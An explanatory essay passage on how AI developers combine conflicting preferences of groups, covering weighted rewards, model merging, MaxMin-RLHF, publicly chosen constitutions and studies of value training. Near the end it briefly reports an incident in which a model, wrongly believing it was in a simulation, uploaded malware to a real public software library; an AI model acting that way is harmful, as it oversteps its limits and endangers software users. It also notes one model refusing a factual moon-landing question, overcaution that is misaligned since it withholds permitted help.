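Each question on its own still splits 70–30 in both groups. But the developer can now see that thirty parents in the other hundred twice rejected going through the phone together, and that nobody in the original hundred did so twice.

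Halpern and colleagues describe two sets of 2026 results, one for people whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and one for people who always choose the response they prefer. Both assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's known features, so a choice between one pair of responses is also evidence about other pairs. Even then, one comparison per person can't show which response an egalitarian should prefer. With two comparisons from each person, and some further structural conditions that Halpern and colleagues call mild, a developer can work out the full distribution of types of people in the population and then optimise any welfare function, including those that strongly penalise inequality.

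Asking people the same question twice can also show how strongly they feel. If the parents in towns A and B answered their question twice, 77% in town A would give the same answer both times, compared with 51% in town B. This only helps if the noise in the two answers is independent. People who remember their first answer will repeat it, which would make mild preferences look strong.

Collecting more comparisons does not help if the training method ignores who made them. Gölz and colleagues show that with two or more comparisons per person, the limit $D(\eta)$ still applies to any method that gives little probability to a response that loses to every other response in a majority vote. The Borda count and Nash learning both have this property, which most people would want in a voting rule. In the example with 19 passionate parents, removing one or two of them makes their response narrowly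 lose every majority vote, but it still has the highest average utility.

Other kinds of data can supply the missing information. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that asking people to pick the best of three responses can, under suitable conditions, identify nearly everything about a population. They also mention work on response times, which are evidence of how strongly people feel about a choice.

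### Group targets that standard data can serve

Standard data record comparisons but not who made them. This is enough for any target defined by the percentage of people who prefer one response to another, such as following the majority, choosing the highest Borda score or computing a maximal lottery. If the target is the highest average satisfaction, these data allow only an approximation, and the worst-case loss depends on the method and on where the candidate responses came from. The loss will usually be smaller, particularly where people care about a question to a similar degree.

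Pairwise percentages aren't enough to find the response that is best for the worst-off person. They also aren't enough to match people's favourite answers, since the two groups of parents have the same percentages but different first choices. With three responses, two linked comparisons per parent are enough to count first choices, because a response's share of first choices is the share of parents who prefer it to both of the others. With more responses, developers need longer rankings or assumptions about how people's preferences are related.

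This counts against premise 2, that the input format can express a group target. Enough comparisons from Ana determine what she wants, but the same kind of record from a hundred people leaves several of the main group targets undetermined. The remedy can take little extra work. The rankings from InstructGPT's contractors already linked the answers one person gave to several questions, but the loss ignored this link because it treated each pair separately.

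## Trading off stakeholders by mixing objectives or model weights

Once the data show which answers came from the same person, a developer can train one reward model on the parents who put privacy first and another on those who put checking first, but must then combine the two. Most methods for doing this come from work on balancing qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which one person may want at the same time. Researchers have applied these methods to groups of people by training one reward model per subgroup instead of one per quality.

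### Weighted sums of rewards

The simplest method adds the rewards up. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the reward models and $w_1, \dots, w_k$ are weights that add up to one, policy optimisation uses

$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

and otherwise runs as before. On the phone question, the privacy parents' satisfaction scores for leaving the phone alone, going through it together and checking it were 9, 6 and 1, and the checking parents' scores were 2, 6 and 9. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which match the head count, favour leaving the phone alone. Any weight between 0.38 and 0.57 on the privacy parents favours going through it together, so a weighted sum can select a compromise.

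The developer sets these weights openly, whereas in pooled training they depend on how many annotators each subgroup supplies. This makes the method more target-agnostic in the neutrality sense, although adding rewards still commits the developer to a broadly utilitarian way of combining them.

Each choice of weights on the objectives needs its own training run. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that small changes in what people want can greatly change which model is best, so covering the possible trade-offs takes many runs at closely spaced weights.

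Raising an objective's weight doesn't always raise its score either. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models learned to write process models, which are formal descriptions of a workflow. When the reward for correct syntax had 60% of the total weight instead of a third, the syntax score fell from 0.926 to 0.662, because the language model had come to produce similar, rule-breaking outputs whatever the input. This is one narrow task, but it is a reason not to assume that a subgroup with more weight will get a better model.

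### Averaging models instead of rewards

Rewarded soups avoid the separate runs. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the same starting model on each reward, which gives $k$ sets of parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ (the numbers a network learns in training), and then averages them:

$$\theta_\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\, \theta_i$$

The coefficients $\lambda_i$ add up to one, and the developer can choose them after training by testing several mixtures on a few prompts. With two rewards, two training runs cover the whole range of trade-offs.

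It isn't obvious that this should work. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and averaging networks trained from scratch generally fails. Fine-tuning from a shared start moves the parameters only a little, however, and the models on the straight line between two fine-tuned copies tend to perform well too. Researchers call this property linear mode connectivity. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains it with a bound on the performance lost along the line, which tightens as the two sets of parameters get closer. Rame and colleagues add that averaging the parameters of nearby models approximates averaging their predictions. They state the property they need as a working hypothesis, for every reward $R_j$ and every choice of coefficients:

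$$R_j\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, R_j(\theta_i)$$

If one specialised model scores 8 on completeness and the other scores 4, an even mixture of the two must score at least 6.

The hypothesis held in their experiments. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a language model, to write summaries, using one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They compared the full range of mixtures with a series of weighted-sum runs by measuring the area between each method's results and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, the soups scored 0.367 and the weighted sums 0.340. On Reddit posts, the soups scored 1.176 and the weighted sums 1.186. The soups did about as well with much less training. They did better than weighted sums at generating images and slightly worse at making a simulated humanoid walk.

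These tests are weaker evidence about people who disagree. On several of the text tasks, including the chatbot assistant, the reward models all scored whether an answer was adequate and differed only in how their developers had built them. The conflict was sharper in a test of locating objects in images, where training the model to find small objects made it worse at finding large ones. Averaging the specialised models equally only recovered the starting model's performance, and training on the combined reward did no better.

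In theory, exactly opposed rewards cancel out when they are mixed with equal weights, so policy optimisation returns the reference policy. This would happen in the earlier example, where one subgroup's reward model gave the three responses 1, 0 and −1 and the other's gave them −1, 0 and 1.

### Evidence on merging since 2025

More recent studies support the basic idea but show that a soup often falls short of direct training. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured the barrier between pairs of fine-tuned models, which is how much higher the loss is on the line between them than at its ends. The barrier grew with longer training but stayed moderate even for heavily overfitted models. The paper attributes the moderate barrier to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that freezes the original parameters and trains only a small add-on. According to *Enough is as good as a feast*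 (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning lose less performance when merged than models trained on example answers. That result comes from merging skills such as mathematics and coding, which do not require contradictory answers to the same prompt.

*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that merging specialised models that differ too much can produce a model that does badly on every objective. *MapReduce LoRA* (2025), which concerns image and video generators, raises the possibility that models trained on different rewards end up in separate regions of good performance, with worse models between them.

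In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) provide the most direct test. They used multi-objective direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons on one quality and adjusts the loss with a reward model for the other. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on helpfulness and harmlessness at objective weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. To reach a weight of 0.3, they averaged the models for 0.2 and 0.4 and compared the result with a model trained directly at 0.3. They also tried using the nearest trained model. Both shortcuts helped to cover the range, but neither consistently matched direct training. The conditions favoured merging because the two models' objective weights differed by only 0.2, whereas merging models trained for two opposed subgroups would average the two extremes. Each model came from a single training run, so some of the mismatch may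 be chance.

### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

MaxMin-RLHF drops fixed weights altogether. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first prove what they call an impossibility result for training on a single reward. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights $\phi$. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights learned from everybody's pooled comparisons and $\phi_u^*$ those of group $u$. Then

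$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

where $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the population and $D$ is a limit on the size of the features. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choice probabilities. With more, it measures how distinctive group $u$ is compared with the others. For the hundred parents, the lower bound for the thirty is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times, the bound for the seventy. A second theorem turns this into a minimum gap between the reward that group $u$ gets from the pooled policy and the reward it would get from a policy made for it alone.

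The impossibility theorem is weaker than its name suggests. If two groups want different replies to the same prompt, no single policy can match both groups' ideal policies, including the policy MaxMin-RLHF trains. The theorem does show that the guaranteed error from pooled training is largest for small, distinctive groups.

The method itself has two stages. The first sorts annotators into groups when nobody has labelled them:

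1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The algorithm assigns every annotator to the reward model that makes that person's recorded choices most probable.
3. It retrains each reward model on its assigned annotators, then repeats the assignment until the groups stop changing.

In the second stage, policy optimisation aims at

$$\max_{\pi}\; \Big( \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] \Big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

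At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy towards that group's reward. *MPO* (2025) relates this to the weighted sum. The lowest of several numbers is also their lowest possible weighted average, so the objective amounts to maximising a weighted sum using whichever weights make it smallest for the current policy.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones.

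They then used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. As the imbalance between two groups grew from 1:1 to 10:1, the single reward model's accuracy in predicting the smaller group's choices fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's. Each of the three tests used a different pair of groups, A and B.

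| Training | Test 1: A | Test 1: B | Test 2: A | Test 2: B | Test 3: A | Test 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten times as many in A | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

With a 10:1 imbalance, single-reward training left group B with a model it liked less than the original. But MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from equal numbers of annotators in each group, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, group B gained 2 to 8 percentage points and group A gained up to 2, on a test of only 50 prompts. Group A lost nothing, so the two groups' preferences were compatible enough for one model to serve both better. The clustering sorted every annotator correctly by the fourth round, but this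 was an easy task because GPT-4 simulated all of them from a few preference descriptions, and real annotators rarely divide so cleanly.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-group idea to direct preference optimisation by minimising the highest loss among the groups. During training, each group's weight rises with its loss, so the groups the model fits worst count for more. On data about global opinions, this improved results for the worst-fitted groups and narrowed the gaps between groups.

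Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, their method needs to know every annotator's group. It also adds the group's label to the prompt, so the trained model can give each group a different answer instead of having to find a compromise. Its objective measures how well the model fits each group's choices, not how satisfied the group is. For example, a group whose members choose at random has a loss of at least 0.69 whatever the model does. Once every other group's loss is below 0.69, serving those groups better no longer improves the objective. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst group may be too conservative and lower average performance, and also explore a blend of the worst-group and average objectives.

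### Three responses and two groups

Suppose two groups of equal size value three responses as follows, and the developer puts a weight of $w$ on group 1.

| Response | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Weighted sum | Lower of the two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | $w$ | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | $1-w$ | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

No weighting selects C, because either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5. More generally, *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains that a weighted sum can't reach the inward-curving parts of the Pareto front, the set of outcomes at which one group can gain only if another loses. *ParetoHqD* (2025) adds that when the whole front curves inwards, only its endpoints get the highest weighted total. On the phone question, some weights did select going through the phone together, because both groups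 like it better than an even mix of the other two responses.

A developer who picks the single response that is best for the worse-off group chooses C. But a language model can vary its replies, and if it gives A and B equally often, each group's reward averages 0.5, which is better than C for both. MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' expected rewards, so the even mix scores higher than C on its objective, leaving aside the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

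A weighted sum also does not reliably produce the even mix. At equal weights, A, B and every mix of the two have the same total of 0.5, so the sum does not favor the even one. The penalty breaks the tie, but the result is sensitive to the weights. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives all three responses equally often, equal weights lead to A in 42% of replies, B in 42% and C in 16%, and each group averages 0.48. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the model gives A in 79% of replies, and the averages become 0.83 for group 1 and 0.15 for group 2.

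The developer must therefore decide whether fairness applies to the average over many replies or to each reply. The mix is better on average, but every reply leaves one group with nothing. That may be acceptable for requests that the same people make every day, such as drafting emails, because each group gets the reply it prefers about half the time. It is harder to accept for a one-off question like the one about the phone, where every response except C ignores one of the groups.

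To get C, the developer can score every reply by its lowest value to any group, as in the earlier example with a separate reward model for each subgroup. The scores are 0, 0 and 0.4, which form an ordinary single reward. With the same reference policy and $\beta$, the model gives C in 96% of replies. The result differs from MaxMin-RLHF's because MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over replies and then takes the minimum, while this method takes the minimum for each reply and then averages.

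Standard training can use that reward unchanged. Researchers have also tried building non-linear combinations into the training algorithm, for example by shifting effort towards whichever objective is currently doing worst. Such combinations can in principle reach the inward-curving parts of the front, but *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports practical failures with them, including estimates too noisy for stable training.

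### Whether people can take the place of qualities

The best case for extending these methods to groups assumes that people share the same qualities and differ only in how they weight them, which is how Tsoi and Dönmez describe stakeholders. If parents differ only in how much they value privacy and safety, two specialised models could serve all of them, mixed in different proportions for each parent. The number of training runs would depend on the number of qualities, not the number of people. This breaks down if people disagree about the qualities themselves. Some parents may think that checking a daughter's phone keeps her safe, while others think it teaches her to hide things better.

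Qualities also tend to conflict less than opposed groups do. Tsoi and Dönmez measured how often helpfulness and a second quality favoured different responses in a pair. In a dataset with human ratings, this conflict rate was 3% for correctness, 7% for coherence and 77% for concision. Training improved both helpfulness and the second quality at every weight for correctness and coherence, but at no weight for concision. In a dataset rated by GPT-4, the conflict rate was below 20% for every pair of qualities, yet training never improved both. Long, repetitive replies had distorted the scores in that dataset, so the conflict rate is an imperfect guide to whether training can improve both qualities. The two subgroups of the hundred parents have a conflict rate of 100%, so good results on mildly conflicting qualities are little evidence about them.

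A weighted sum also requires a common scale across groups, which comparisons between responses do not provide. The worst-group objective has a further problem, because the Bradley–Terry loss stays the same when a group's reward model adds a constant to all its scores for a prompt. Adding a constant does not change which response has the highest weighted sum, but it can change which response is best for the worse-off group. In the three-response example, adding 1 to all of group 2's values makes that response A. To use the worst-group objective, a developer has to fix a zero point for each group, such as the average score of the reference policy's replies, and that choice affects who counts as worst off.

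Someone also has to set the weights. With helpfulness and harmlessness, a developer can adjust them until a sample of replies looks right, because one person can judge both qualities. But Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, argue that such objectives have "no natural scalarization", and ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. Instead of using fixed weights, their method trains the model's replies to win as many comparisons as possible on one primary quality, while requiring a minimum win rate on each of the others. The algorithm raises the weight on any quality that falls below its minimum. In a toy problem with a known Pareto front, the method came close to the front, while direct preference optimisation on pooled data missed large parts of it.

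With groups of people, a floor is easier to explain than a weight, and it resembles the satisfaction floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues tested. But the developer has to name one group as primary, which is harder to defend than making helpfulness the primary quality. In the three-response example, with a floor of 0.4 on group 2's average value, the best policy for group 1 gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Group 1 then gets an average value of 0.6, and group 2 gets only its minimum of 0.4.

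Weights and minimums are closely related, and Ding and colleagues prove a version of this for dividing a budget of human labels among people. Maximising the plain average can leave a group below its minimum even when the budget could meet every group's minimum. If the groups don't overlap, some set of weights always has a solution that meets every minimum, but the developer has to know the minimums to find those weights.

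Rame and colleagues let users choose their own mixture after training instead of setting one trade-off for everyone. This serves many individual targets but leaves open what a shared default should be. The researchers warn that such personalisation could reinforce users' biases and narrow the information they see, and suggest limiting it.

Finally, a developer can name the qualities in advance and have any annotator score any response on them, whereas groups of people have to be identified. Clustering people by past choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, assumes that the groups stay the same across subjects. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues object that preferences depend heavily on context, so parents who agree about phones may disagree about religion or homework. Labelled groups can overlap, and Wu and Bodhwani point out that weighting groups by size gives the population's views only if everybody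 belongs to exactly one group. If a developer gave one weight to fathers and another to parents who favour checking, a father who favours checking would count twice.

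## Constitutional training with principles chosen by the public

The methods for mixing rewards all need someone to set a weight, a minimum or a zero point for each group. Constitutional training lets people combine their views earlier, in the wording of the principles. Training can then proceed as if one person had written them. In the closest thing to a controlled test of this idea, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One constitution came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the other from about a thousand members of the American public.

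### Choosing principles by vote

The 1,002 participants were American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. Huang and colleagues screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had problems with its data. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. After 30 votes, a participant could add a statement about how an AI chatbot should behave. The researchers started the list with 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution.

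Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, unintelligible or irrelevant, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything, so a preference could enter the constitution only if the training method could act on it.

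Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. The researchers then ranked the statements by a score called group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

To score a statement $s$, one estimates the chance that a random member of each opinion group $g$ agrees with it, then multiplies these chances together. A statement that nobody in one group supports scores 0, however popular it is in the other. With two groups, this ranks statements in the same order as the welfare function $w_1$ from the first section, applied to the groups' rates of agreement. Huang and colleagues report groups of 708 and 386 members, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants. But group sizes do not enter the formula, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

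Suppose the hundred parents vote on four statements, and Polis finds the privacy and checking subgroups. The percentages are invented.

| Statement | Privacy parents who agree | Checking parents who agree | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should care about children's safety | 95% | 98% | 0.93 |
| The AI should respect people's privacy | 98% | 88% | 0.86 |
| The AI should advise parents against searching a teenager's phone | 90% | 10% | 0.09 |
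| The AI should help parents search a teenager's phone | 10% | 90% | 0.09 |

In the real experiment, a statement needed a score of at least 0.723 to get into the constitution. That means 85% support in each group if both agree at the same rate, or 72% in one if the other is unanimous. Only the two general statements would qualify here, although 66% of all parents support advising against a search. The parents still disagree about whether safety or privacy should prevail when the two conflict, and their constitution does not settle it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included each principle independently and left trade-offs to the model. The model would therefore answer the phone question with whatever balance it had learned from pretraining and its other training data, which counts against premise 1.

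The score also protects only the groups that Polis finds. Suppose one group has 350 members and 50 of them strongly object to a statement. The group's agreement rate is still 86%, and with 95% agreement in the other group, the statement scores 0.81 and is included.

The median score was 0.70, so the cut-off excluded more than half of the 275 statements. Opinion wasn't sharply divided even before the cut-off. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is an even split, and the median statement scored 0.25, which is a split of seven to one if nobody passes. They took this to suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides. That may be right, but they also point out that people can agree on a high-level principle and disagree about how to apply it. The cut-off removed most of the disagreement in the votes, so the experiment tests the kind of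 group target most like an individual one, where the group largely agrees.

### Fitting the constitution to the algorithm

The researchers arrived at the figure of 0.723 by going down the ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They did not base it on a judgement about how much agreement is enough. They reasoned that the closer the public constitution was to the standard one in length and density of ideas, the more likely their training algorithms ("which we did not modify") were to succeed.

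This made the two models easier to compare, but it meant changing the target to suit the technique. The experiment can't show that constitutional training would work equally well with twenty principles, or with all 275 statements, some of which contradict each other. The researchers' caution also suggests that they did not take premise 3 for granted, at least about the form of a constitution.

They mention an alternative that would have kept every statement and used the votes to decide how often training draws on each. With the hundred parents, the model that compares responses would then sometimes apply the principle against searching phones and sometimes the one in favour. Its labels would conflict as the parents' own comparisons did, and the reward model would again have to resolve the conflict.

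Smaller editorial choices also affected the outcome. Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times, and because constitutional training draws principles at random, repeating an idea gives it more weight. The researchers merged the public's repeated statements to avoid favouring some ideas arbitrarily, though they accept that some principles probably matter more to people than others. Several researchers did the merging independently and resolved their differences by consensus. They also reworded each statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

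About half of the concepts in the public's finished constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused more on bad behaviour to avoid.

### Two models with one difference

Huang and colleagues used the same pretraining data, human feedback on helpfulness, prompts, settings, number of training steps and random seed for both models. They included Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model with the same architecture, to check that the training had worked.

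| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness or harmfulness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The label in the last row is uncertain because Huang and colleagues call this rating "harmlessness" in their text and "Harmfulness" in their table. People found the public model slightly more harmful than the standard one if the text is right, and slightly less harmful if the table is right. The text also confusingly concludes from this score that people found the standard model "slightly more helpful". The difference is small either way, since a lead of 22 Elo points means winning about 53% of comparisons, and it is only just statistically significant.

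The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used a benchmark that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and records how often a model relies on a stereotype. The public model was less biased than the standard model in all nine categories and less biased than Claude Instant in six. The drop was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. However, the researchers note that other scholars have criticised bias benchmarks for failing to capture the harms they are meant to measure. The researchers also trained only one model on each constitution, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

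Huang and colleagues also compared the models' answers on political surveys with those of Americans from "very conservative" to "very liberal". The two models leaned the same way, but the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group. This is probably because it more often declined to give an opinion, in keeping with the public's principles about impartiality. People who answer surveys do give opinions, so declining makes a model's answers less like those of any group.

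A representative sample of the public thus produced a model that was less representative of the public's opinions. Participants had said how a chatbot should behave, and many wanted it to be impartial, so this isn't necessarily a failure. Following principles the public endorses is a different group target from matching the public's answers, and principles chosen by vote may help a model meet the first target while moving it somewhat further from the second.

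The public model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the scientific consensus is that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Two of the researchers wrote the prompts for examples like these to bring out differences, so the examples show that the constitutions had some effect but not how large it was.

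None of the tests measured how faithfully either model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and call for metrics that would. The two models scored equally well on mathematics, which shows that the public's principles did not damage the model's abilities. Constitutional training was target-agnostic in the procedural sense for this target, since the algorithm ran unchanged, but the evidence that it was target-agnostic in the performance sense is indirect. As for neutrality, the researchers chose the population, the starting statements, the consensus formula and the cut-off, but they did so openly and published the votes for others to analyse.

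### Public input since 2024

OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants from its models in a public document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared it with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them living in the United States. Participants ranked four responses to each of between 5 and 20 prompts, rather than voting on principles. OpenAI chose prompts where people might reasonably differ about the ideal answer. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

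The 80% figure measures how well people's choices matched one model's reading of the Model Spec, not how many people approve of the document. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had previously trained on human preference data, which probably influenced its reading. Some of the agreement may therefore not come from the Model Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

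OpenAI drafted changes from these disagreements and reviewed them internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It focused on preferences that participants shared. It said disagreements among participants revealed "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone" and left them to future research. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

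In January 2026, OpenAI researchers returned to those disagreements in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset from the same participants. They had also rated criteria for a good response to each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including ones that conflict. A core version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen for their high average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues say that this version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

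In one prompt, a parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The core criteria include avoiding personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A reply can hardly do both, and a parent with traditional religious beliefs would probably object to the affirmation. The full version preserves more of the range of opinion, but its scoring rule uses each criterion's average rating. If half the participants rate a criterion at 8 and the other half at −8, it contributes nothing to the score, just like a criterion that everyone rates 0.

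To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of comparisons, whichever version of the dataset produced the scores. Removing the conflicting criteria therefore barely changed how well the scores predicted a typical person's choice, as expected, since dissenters have little effect on what is typical. Hitzig and colleagues also used the criteria to score five models in the GPT-5 family, which shows how closely existing models match the crowd's wishes but not how well training on the criteria would work.

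Anthropic published an 84-page constitution in January 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, contrasts it with the earlier, concise list of principles and describes it as an extended explanation of why Claude should behave in certain ways. Agree-or-disagree votes on short statements suited the list but are a poor way to write or amend a long argument, so anyone who repeated the 2024 experiment today would have to change the method of consultation.

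Anthropic has sought advice on its new constitution instead of votes. Outside reviewers included academic lawyers, a judge and a Vatican official. One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, observed that Anthropic has openly acknowledged that its constitution does not flow "from the governed". Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes dialogues with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and the company hopes these dialogues might inform the constitution. Anthropic has also interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users, according to its *Societal Impacts* page, and surveyed 52,000 Americans, according to Creative Salon's *Anthropic takes on AI's hardest questions*. But it asked them about their hopes and worries, and those answers would need a great deal of interpretation before they became principles for training.

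### Are some principles harder to train than others?

Premise 3 also requires that the content of the principles makes no difference to how well training works. OpenAI does not believe this of its own methods. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that different aspects of behaviour, such as safety boundaries, personality and expressing uncertainty, "often require different techniques and have different failure modes". When the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026, CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that current models did not fully reflect the new version and that OpenAI was exploring new training methods.

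Wide agreement on a principle does not make it easy to train a model to follow it. Harvard Gazette recounts an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library. This arguably broke one of the constitution's absolute rules, which any public would probably have approved.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured how training a model on one value changes its adherence to others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's 2026 constitution and trained four pretrained models on one value at a time, using two methods. One was direct preference optimisation, with 4,000 pairs of responses per value, where one response in each pair followed the value more closely. The other trained the models to imitate written examples of the value.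 They then tested each trained model on scenarios in which two values recommend different actions.

Let $a$ be how often the original model acts on value $v_2$ in these scenarios, and $a'$ how often it does so after training on $v_1$. The effect of the training is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

If a model acted on honesty in 60% of cases and training on friendliness raised this to 80%, the effect would be 0.5, because training closed half of the gap to 100%. If the rate instead fell to 30%, the effect would be −0.5.

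Training on a value consistently moved the models towards it, which supports premise 3. But only 49 of the 66 values could be trained with direct preference optimisation, because six public preference datasets had too few suitable pairs for the other 17. Those 17 may be no harder for a model to learn, but a developer who wants to teach them from comparisons has to collect new data. A group whose members care about uncommon values is more likely to have this problem.

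The side effects are more troubling for principles chosen by vote. Liu and colleagues tested whether similar values rise and fall together, using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects. Similarity between the model's activations (the numbers inside the network while it processes text) as it applied each value had a correlation of up to 0.45. A similarity score is the same in both directions, but training on one value can affect a second more than training on the second affects the first, so no measure of this kind could score above about 0.89.

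Participants in a Polis vote see only descriptions of principles, so they may endorse two without knowing that training on one weakens the other. For instance, the public constitution includes "Choose the response that is most friendly", and Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Many participants would presumably have objected to that. The remedy may be to train a trial model and let people judge its behaviour before they settle on a list, since even the best predictor here is far from reliable.

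Liu and colleagues also found that the similarity of a target's values, measured from activations, correlates with the trained model's robustness to adversarial pressure. If this holds generally, a constitution that combines dissimilar values from a divided public may produce a less robust model than one drawn from a single outlook. However, OpenAI reported a welcome side effect in 2026: adding a small share of data on beneficial traits to otherwise standard reinforcement learning improved a model's alignment well beyond the situations in that data.

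Other evidence concerns model values that resist change. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 language models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey on ten dimensions, such as power, tradition and self-direction. Most of the models differed more from their closest country than any two countries differed from each other. Of 21 representative models, 11 also gave less varied answers than the people of any country.

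These models show two tendencies. With what Zhang, Chen and colleagues call "swing", small changes in a question's wording can alter the answer. With "rigidity", the model keeps returning to the same stance even when a prompt instructs it otherwise. The researchers' proposed method diagnoses each value dimension separately. A developer can change a flexible value with a prompt or by having the model reason before it answers, but changing a rigid one requires retraining some or all of the model's parameters. Two principles with equal public support could therefore take very different amounts of work to build into a model.

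Some of the evidence for rigidity is weaker than the term suggests. In one demonstration, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted which emoji belonged with a tweet and often repeated the same wrong answer, but this could just mean they are bad at guessing emojis. The survey comparison is more relevant, though a model's answers to a questionnaire may not match what it does when a parent asks for advice. The developers' earlier training may also have narrowed the models' answers.

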